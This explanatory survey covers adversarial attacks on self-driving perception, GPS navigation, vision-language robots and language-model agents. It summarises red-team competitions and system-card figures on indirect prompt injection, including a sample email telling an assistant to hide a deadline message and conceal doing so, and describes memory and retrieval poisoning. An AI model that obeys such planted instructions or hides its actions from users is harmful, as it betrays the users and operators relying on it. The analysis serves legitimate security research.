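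The researchers attacked two small classifiers that they had trained and knew completely. One recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy, and the other recognised mostly German signs with 95.7% accuracy. For the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by test, they filmed the approach from about 250 feet (76 metres) with a phone mounted on a car, at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen.

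| Altered sign | Classifier | Success in stationary photographs | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a full-size printed poster | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-style words | American | 66.7% | – |
| Right-turn sign with a faded arrow | American | 73.3% | – |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

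The graffiti-style words failed five times, all within 10 feet of the sign, where a car should already have braked. The experiments measured only wrong labels, because the classifiers ran on recorded images and did not control anything. The researchers also cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they made the cropping partly random, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They produced a wrong label of any kind in 90% of cases on the American classifier and 100% on the German one.

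A moving car has to find a sign in an uncropped image before it can classify it. A 2017 reply was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) moved the attack from the sign to the camera, using a dotted sticker that made a classifier mislabel the objects in view. The attacker then doesn't have to alter every sign, but needs access to the victim's camera.

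Later experiments tested commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, and claims this was the first successful attack on such a system. The measured outcome was again a wrong label, and a result from one system is weak evidence of how other manufacturers' cars would respond.

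### Four production cars on a rooftop

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks that hide traffic signs from cars. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States, and chose the three methods that had already worked on unfamiliar AI models in physical tests. These were the later version of Eykholt and colleagues' method, made for detectors, and the methods of Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). Since car makers do not publish their software, the researchers computed each pattern on two public detectors and relied on it to work on the cars' systems too.

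Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs, including one that could read both. The researchers attacked each of these five functions with six patterns (three methods on two detectors), giving 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 miles per hour from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver the sign when it mattered, so the tests measured missing displays rather than wrong movements.

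Every car recognised the unaltered signs on every run. Of the 30 combinations, two worked all three times and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The method of Jia and colleagues failed every time, although they had reported a success rate of 89.8% and a successful attack on an unnamed commercial car.

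| Unit counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test drives with an altered sign | 6 of 90 | 6.7% |
| Combinations of pattern and function | 2 of 30 | 6.7% |
| Functions that at least one pattern defeated | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Cars that at least one pattern fooled | 1 of 4 | 25% |

Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, so an attacker who knew that model and the right pattern might succeed nearly every time. The same car still read speed-limit signs correctly. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and a brand's other models may use different software.

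#### How a car's memory of signs changes the result

To look for a reason, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. On every run, three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there. Object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

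With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work during the entire approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach contains m periods long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in each with probability x. If the periods are independent, then

hiding succeeds with probability xᵐ

a fake sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

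For x = 50% and m = 5, hiding works about 3% of the time and a fake sign works about 97% of the time. Averaging over single images would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to photographs of printed stop signs taken at distances up to 30 metres. The averages over images were measured on research models. The rates for a system with memory were calculated, and are averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and different assumptions about how quickly a car stores a sign. The full-access and transfer columns are not comparable because they use different target models.

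| Hiding method | Full access, average over images | Full access, system with memory | Transfer, average over images | Transfer, system with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

With full access to the model, Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the sign in every image taken from 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of images from 5 to 10 metres. A car that stores earlier detections would probably record the sign at that closer range. Zhao and colleagues also designed a fake sign, which fooled the fully known model in about a third as many images as their hiding attack. Against a system with memory, however, the calculated success rate was 87.6% for the fake sign and 45.1% for the hiding attack.

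Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate on real cars. The attacks fooled only one car, which had a memory for signs, and they all failed on the only car without one. Some patterns may not have transferred to the manufacturers' models, which nobody outside the companies can inspect.

The slow speed may also have made the 6.67% success rate lower than it would be in normal driving. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, whereas the researchers assume that a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds in normal driving. By their formula, more time in view makes it harder to hide a sign from a car with a memory. Speed would not explain the failures against the car without a memory, however. The 6.67% also does not cover fake signs, which the researchers did not try on the four cars.

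### Signs and pedestrians made of light

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested false objects on two commercial driver-assistance systems, Tesla's Autopilot and the Mobileye 630. They added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. A demonstration of the attack showed the sign for 500 milliseconds in a corner of the screen. They also projected the image of a pedestrian onto the road, and the Tesla braked. The Mobileye 630 issued false alerts.

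The Tesla test made a real car take a wrong action, so it is stronger evidence of danger than any of the road-sign experiments. However, a successful demonstration does not establish a success rate, and the tests used hardware from 2020 or earlier. The results fit the prediction that creating a false object is easier than hiding a real one, since the false object had to appear for only a fraction of a second.

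A phantom is a flat image made of light, not a solid object, so a second kind of sensor could expose it. *Securing Tesla and Mobileye from Split-Second Phantom Attacks*, RSA Conference's summary of a talk about the attack, describes a countermeasure that uses four neural networks to judge whether a detected object is authentic.

In an earlier version of the study, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) identify a different weakness: cars have no deployed communication system for checking what they see with a third party. They also explain that nobody had yet encountered such attacks outside experiments because earlier methods risked exposing the attacker. Displaying the sign on a billboard would reduce that risk.

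### False echoes for lidar

A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. Each echo becomes one point in a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the sensor treats an attacker's pulse as a genuine echo because both arrive through the same physical channel. Earlier researchers had used this to add points at distances they chose, some very close to the victim's car.

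Adding false points to LiDAR data does not necessarily create a false obstacle. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) fed recordings of such points into Baidu Apollo, self-driving software, and varied their angle and shape. None of these untargeted attempts produced an obstacle. A real car fills a much wider angle and returns many more points than the recordings contained, so the detection stage discarded the false points even though the sensor had registered them.

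Sensor fusion adds a check on lidar, since the camera image should show no car where the lidar reports a false one. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack that evades this check. The attacker places false lidar points along the line from the victim's vehicle through a real car. The camera image also shows a car in that direction, and it indicates direction much more accurately than distance, so the data from the two sensors appear consistent. The fused result may then contain an extra car, omit the real one or put it at the wrong distance.

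In a physical test, the researchers held false points steady behind a real vehicle and controlled the points' distance. The outcome measured was false sensor data. The researchers did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the target and the attacker's equipment moving, as they usually would be on a road.

Lidar also helps a car find its own position by matching each point cloud to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) scores places by how much a few false points there would disturb the match, and attacks from the most vulnerable ones. In experiments with real ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three popular methods tested. The experiments measured errors in the estimated position, from which the paper infers that a car could leave the road or ignore a traffic light.

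An attacker may not need a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the car's own pulses, making false obstacles appear and hiding real ones. Controlled experiments with real mirrors confirmed the geometry. In Autoware, an open driving system, the false data disrupted object detection, and the effects reached the planning stage, triggering hazardous driving behaviour.

*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence that compares a car's point cloud with those of its neighbours. It assumes that an attacker can usually target only one vehicle at a time, so points that appear in one car's scan but not in the others are suspicious. The method correctly detected each type of attack in a driving simulator. However, it would need the communication between vehicles that Nassi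 and colleagues found missing, and the assumption may not hold for mirrors, because a roadside mirror can redirect the pulses of several cars.

### Counterfeit satellite signals

GPS satellites broadcast civilian signals in a public, unencrypted format, so a receiver cannot reliably tell a good imitation from the real signal. An attacker can transmit slightly stronger signals that match the real ones at first, then gradually shift the position the receiver calculates. Todd Humphreys' group at the University of Texas at Austin tested this on a drone and a yacht.

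*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test at White Sands Missile Range in which a small helicopter drone hovered about 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from a transmitter sending false signals. The signals captured the drone's receiver at once. When they indicated that the drone was drifting one way, its autopilot flew it the other way to compensate, and a safety pilot had to keep it from drifting out of control.

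The drone measured its height with an altimeter, but it used the vertical speed reported by GPS to predict its height between altimeter readings. The researchers forced it down three times by falsifying that speed so that the drone appeared to be climbing. The altimeter did not prevent this because the fusion software still let the false GPS speed influence the height estimate.

Their control was brief and depended on knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time. Shepard and colleagues consider it easy to crash a drone this way but hard to steer it precisely. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* later found, similarly, that popular drones from DJI and Autel were still vulnerable in a test chamber, but that a complete takeover required carefully adjusting the signals during the attack.

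In June 2013, the group took its transmitter aboard a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, Bhatti and Humphreys describe making the ship appear to drift sideways, first at 0.5 metres per second and then, once the error had reached 200 metres, at 2 metres per second. The captain trusted the display and corrected for what looked like an ocean current. He kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned line while the ship itself moved onto a parallel course about 700 metres away.

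The yacht had two GPS antennas, and both received the false signals. According to UT Austin, the attack set off no alarms, unlike jamming, which blocks the signal. A duplicate sensor protects against a broken receiver but not against a false signal that reaches both sensors.

Bhatti and Humphreys later ran a consistency check on the recorded data. It estimated the ship's position from its compass and speed, and looked for differences from GPS that were too large for an ordinary current to explain. In tests with five different start times, the check never detected the slow stage before the error reached 200 metres, but it detected the faster stage in time in four of them.

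The check helps more when the ship has more room. In one calculation, with a safe margin of 200 metres, such as in a harbour approach, the worst attack considered had an average 90% chance of exceeding the margin undetected. In a similar calculation for a margin of 7 kilometres, the chance was near zero. Comparing radar with the charted coastline could help close to land, but charts and radar often match so poorly that crews do not trust the comparison.

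Past accidents suggest that crews may also miss clear warnings. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its GPS antenna cable came loose. The position on its display was 31 kilometres off, but the crew kept trusting it even after an expected buoy did not appear and a lookout saw the water change colour.

### Written signs that steer robots

Some experimental robots and drones use a vision-language model to interpret a scene and choose the next command. These models read any text in view, so an attacker can attempt indirect prompt injection through the camera by writing an instruction on a sign that the model may follow. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed a search for the wording, colours and placement most likely to work across many views of a scene. They assumed the attacker could query the model and knew the operator's instructions to it, but not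 its parameters.

The researchers attacked GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, in three tasks: choosing a roof for an emergency landing, finding a particular police car from a drone, and deciding what a car should do at a junction. They also tested printed signs on a small robot car. Another robot vehicle was directly in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows the share of new images on which each model gave the attacker's chosen answer, with and without a sign.

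| Task and end point | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing: wrong choice of roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Vehicle search: wrong label | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving: wrong command | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle: wrong command | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route: wrong command | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

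InternVL often gave the dangerous answer without any attack, so its rates with a sign overstate the sign's effect. In the driving task, the sign raised the rate of dangerous answers by only about 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to attack on new images because it reads text better. If so, newer models could become more vulnerable as their reading improves, unless their developers also train them to rely less on text in images.

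The wording of the sign mattered more than its appearance, but both contributed. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a well-chosen phrase in plain black and white worked in 25.5% of cases, a poor phrase with optimised colours in 6.3%, and the best combination in 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving task, which could make an attack less obvious to bystanders.

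Burbano and colleagues used a real camera, sign and lighting in the robot-car test, but they scored it on photographs from the car's camera, so the test measured wrong commands. They measured wrong movements in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on a clear roof. With a sign on a neighbouring roof full of debris, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, while its height, its viewing angle and the lighting changed during the approach.

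In one robot-car example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that driving forward could cause a collision, but the model treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Comparing images from two cameras would not expose this attack, because the sign is physically present and would appear in both. The researchers propose filters that look for instructions in the image or check whether those instructions influenced the command, but a driving system cannot ignore all text because it has to obey genuine road signs. The robot-car test scored only the model's command, so it does not show whether a separate obstacle sensor that could override the command and brake would have prevented a collision.

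## Red-team tests of prompt injection against language-model agents

GPT-4o followed a written sign in the robot-car test because it treated text in the scene as a command. Agents that handle office work, shopping or programming encounter malicious instructions in e-mails, web pages and code. AI companies and government institutes measure how often agents follow such instructions by paying people to write them or training another model to do so.

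### Why a model takes data for instructions

A language model predicts what comes next in a single sequence of tokens. When the model works as an agent, a program assembles that sequence from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned so far. If the model outputs a command to open an e-mail, the program adds the e-mail's text to the end of the sequence containing the user's request and runs the model again.

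Markers in a language model's input show where the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the tool results begin, and developers train models to give the operator and the user priority over tool results. But the model learns this priority from examples, and nothing outside the model enforces it. A database programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models in common use have no equivalent separation.

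Developers also can't train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because users sometimes want those instructions followed, as when they ask an agent to install a program according to its manual. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an attacker can make a harmful instruction look as if it does.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formalising the distinction between indirect injection and direct injection, in which the attacker types the hostile text into the conversation.

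### A marketing e-mail that hides a deadline

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition on the online platform of Gray Swan, an AI red-teaming company. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. The assistant's e-mail tool returns several messages, including one about a critical deadline and one that looks like marketing. The attacker controls only part of the marketing message.

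The hostile text in that message tells the assistant to mark the deadline e-mail as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the assistant does this and gives the user a normal-looking list of the other messages. The user has no reason to open the inbox and misses the deadline. Marking e-mails as read is an ordinary action for this assistant, so a filter that looks for unusual actions would probably miss it. The researchers deliberately chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's task.

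To succeed, an attack had to cause the harm and conceal it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as a particular tool call. A language model then scored the agent's final reply on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply hid the injection and the harmful action from the user. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

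The requirement to conceal the harm lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed the concealment check, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to an operator who cares about the harm whether or not the user notices it.

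### Two competitions

An earlier and larger competition on the same platform, held in March and April 2025, attracted almost 2,000 participants and offered $171,800 in prizes (Zou et al., 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). It allowed direct as well as indirect attacks. In one direct attack, a user persuaded a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. An AI judge made the first decision on each attack, and experts from the UK and US government institutes could review appeals.

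| | 2025 challenge | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Permitted attacks | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Criterion for success | The agent breaks a stated policy | Harm and, in most scenarios, concealment |

The overall rates are almost the same, but the models, the scenarios and the criterion for success all changed between the competitions, so the similarity doesn't show that agents failed to improve.

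Zou and colleagues also give average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect ones and 12.7% overall. These are higher than 3.4% because they are calculated per user session, and a session can presumably contain many attempts. Indirect attacks were most effective at making agents take forbidden actions, with a success rate of 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods and targets, so some of the difference between direct and indirect attacks may come from their choice of targets.

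In the 2026 competition, 464 participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. The published success rates count all attempts, including those that participants did not submit.

Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools through text, at 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a screen and 2.51% for coding agents.

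More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the correlation between science scores and attack success rates was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the way each developer trains its models.

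The developers of several tested models sponsored the competition, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. The organisers hid the models' names from participants so they could not deliberately favour one developer. Most models also faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

#### What the upper bound covers

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks occur or succeed in the real world. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack text, and they knew exactly which tool call to trigger. In the e-mail scenario, a real sender would not normally know what the user had asked or how the assistant's tools identified the deadline e-mail.

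This makes the results an upper bound for the attacker's knowledge but not for skill, since a better attacker with the same information might succeed more often. The results also don't cover attacks over several turns, in which the attacker can respond to what the agent does. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation. That test concerned jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules, so the figures don't carry over to hostile e-mails. But they suggest that single-turn tests can miss much of a model's weakness.

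### What a hundred attempts add

An attacker who fails may be able to try again. Gray Swan tested the effect of repeated attempts with a benchmark of attacks from the 2025 challenge that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 says the test recorded whether the attacker had succeeded after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates against Opus 4.5 as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%.

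If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate is only slightly lower than this after ten attempts, but much lower after a hundred.

The gap is to be expected if some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the targets and no chance on the remaining 37%. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 4.7%. After a hundred attempts, attackers have succeeded against almost all the vulnerable targets, so further attempts gain almost nothing.

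| Attempts | Every target equally vulnerable | 63% of targets vulnerable | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The two numbers behind the third column were fitted to the first and last measurements, so only the middle row tests the assumption. Real targets probably do not divide so neatly. In this example, after ten failures against the same target, the next attempt has about a 3.3% chance of success instead of 4.7%, because the target is now more likely to be a resistant one.

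The attempts may also fail together because they resemble each other. In the 2026 competition, one participant contributed 63 successful attacks that differed only slightly. All presented the situation to the agent as a simulation with its own control panel, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) warns that larger collections of attacks may be just as repetitive, and reports that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. If a hundred attempts are variations on a few ideas, the 37% of targets that withstood them might still be vulnerable to a new one.

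An attacker can also make the failed attempts in private, on a copy of the agent. Dziemian and colleagues reran some of the successful attacks on the same models where they had first succeeded. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker might therefore need hundreds of attempts to find a text that works, but could then use it with roughly even odds of success. For such an attacker, the success rate per attempt mainly indicates how long the search will take.

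The attacks that were hardest to find also transferred best to other models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

### Rates that Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July 2026, gives results for coding, computer-use and browser agents. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and training. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test, run in Anthropic's product Claude Cowork, used attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario.

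Anthropic ran each test with and without added safeguards. For coding and computer use, the safeguards were probes that check tool results for hostile instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a program that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table covers models with extended thinking, a setting in which they reason at length before acting.

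| Agent and model | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios with a success | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
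| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use, Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 was much harder to attack than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in all three tests. A low attack success rate in one setting does not guarantee a low rate in another. Without added safeguards, Mythos 5 followed the attacker's instructions in fewer than one in 200 coding attempts but nearly one in three browser attempts. The tests used different attackers, so the setting alone may not explain the difference.

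Successes also clustered in particular scenarios. Against Opus 5 without safeguards, the computer-use attacker succeeded in about 15 of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. An average over all attempts is of little use to an operator whose task resembles that scenario.

Anthropic also compared its models with competitors on a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0% against Opus 5 and 20.0% against Sol. It was 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6. Meta's Muse Spark was the most robust model not made by Anthropic, at 16.5%.

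The Claude models ran without added safeguards in this comparison, while the others ran through their public services, which may have included them, so safeguards cannot explain Anthropic's lead. But Anthropic published the comparison to accompany its own product, and a fixed set of attacks may miss each model's particular weaknesses.

Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases on an earlier benchmark, which Anthropic retired because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. The 2.0% for Opus 5 comes from a test with different attacks and a different number of attempts, so the difference between the two rates can't be attributed to the model alone.

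### A model trained to attack

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained in simulated situations against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could avoid every attack by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

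OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on its own copy of the 2026 competition's scenarios, which had not been part of GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

These percentages count scenarios, not attempts, and a program can make far more attempts than a person. GPT-5.1 joined the original competition late and received fewer attempts than the other models, which would have lowered the human result if OpenAI's figure comes from that competition. Even so, the test shows that people had missed most of this model's weaknesses. The competition's rates were an upper bound for attackers with less information, but attackers with more skill or time could clearly exceed them.

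GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An agent made by Andon Labs ran the machine and could set prices, order stock and manage customers' orders. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

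This is a single case, and OpenAI gives no success rate for it. The test is still valuable because the target was a working system rather than a benchmark scenario, and the attacks that GPT-Red developed in simulation also worked on that system. An outside attacker would first have to learn enough about the machine to build a similar simulation. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

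One family of attacks imitates the model's reasoning, so that the model appears to have already approved the harmful action. This strategy had the highest success rate in the 2026 competition, working in 4.3% of attempts across all models. GPT-Red's direct version of the attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the direct version worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

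Overall, GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of attempts. Anthropic's comparison put the rate for the same model at 3.1%, about sixty times as high. The results are compatible because the tests differed. OpenAI tested direct attacks, in new situations, from a program that had helped train the model, while Anthropic tested indirect attacks written by people. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence about an attacker whose methods were not part of GPT-5.6's training.

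OpenAI claims in its safety overview that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions. This does not show how often indirect injection would succeed, because a model that refuses a user's forbidden requests may still follow instructions in a stranger's e-mail.

### Whether developers can remove the flaw

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. The article's title is more hopeful, based on the absence of successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as calling Opus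 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

The warning and the test results can both be right. Training alone cannot guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection as long as it reads trusted and untrusted text in one sequence, while the tests measured only how often particular attacks worked. For operators, the important disagreement is over whether the success rate will stay near zero when attackers adapt.

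The main reason to doubt these results is that the scenarios are fixed. Anthropic selected the 129 browser scenarios and made ten attempts in each, none of which succeeded. With a random sample of 129 situations a browser agent might meet, zero successes would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of all such situations, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is larger here because the sample was not random. An attacker who knew about auto mode could also design a text to get past both the probes and the second program.

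In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Shade had failed in every computer-use scenario against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks. In the computer-use test of July 2026, Shade succeeded in seven of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8, a later model. Opus 4.8 may have been less resistant to attack than Opus 4.5, the attacker may have become stronger, or both. Either way, the 2025 result did not show that Anthropic had solved prompt injection for computer-use agents.

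In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done with defences for image classifiers. Anthropic cites the paper in both system cards and warns against relying on fixed sets of attacks. Its earlier cards also included a programme that rewarded outsiders for attacking the newest model. Anthropic was still setting up the Opus 5 programme when it published that model's card, so the near-zero results don't include attacks from the programme.

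There are also reasons to take the improvement seriously. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in every setting Anthropic tested, including computer use, where Shade trained directly on the test scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know their target so well, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Auto mode adds one check on incoming text and another on outgoing actions, and an attack must get past both.

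For *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Clubic interviewed five experts at a French security conference in October 2026. They agreed that no model was infallible and that companies should build protection around the model. All five work for companies that sell security products, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that limit what a deceived agent can do, because the same attacks worked on models from many developers.

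A low success rate can still matter when many agents read the same text. If 10,000 agents visit a public page containing an injection that works 0.2% of the time, it will mislead about 20 of them. An attacker who tests many texts can publish the one that works best, and its success rate may be far above the average.

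## Experiments on agents' tools, memory and retrieved documents

In most of the red-team tests, the agent read the hostile text while working on the task. An attacker can also plant text for an agent to find later, in a document library, the agent's notes about a user, the description of a tool or a message to another agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on attacks against agents up to July 2026. The researchers screened 186 sources, kept 98, and extracted 284 distinct attacks and 452 safeguards.

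### Six stages from insertion to recovery

The review divides an attack into six stages. Suppose an insurer's agent consults a library of repair guides:

1. Insertion: the attacker adds a false guide to the library.
2. Exposure and selection: weeks later, an employee asks about a repair and the agent retrieves the guide.
3. Interpretation and planning: the model treats the guide as evidence or as an instruction.
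4. Activation and action: the agent approves an inflated payment.
5. Persistence and propagation: the agent saves the false rule in its memory or passes it to another agent.
6. Detection, containment and recovery: the operator notices, limits the damage and removes the guide and every copy of the rule.

An attacker can plant text long before it causes harm, because stored text has no effect until a later request brings it back. In the review, 31 of 34 attacks on memory and retrieval took effect only on retrieval or recall, while 52 of 57 prompt-injection attacks took effect when the agent processed the hostile text. A test that ends with the first conversation will miss the delayed harm. An investigator who reads only the conversation in which the agent misbehaved may not find the attacker's document there.

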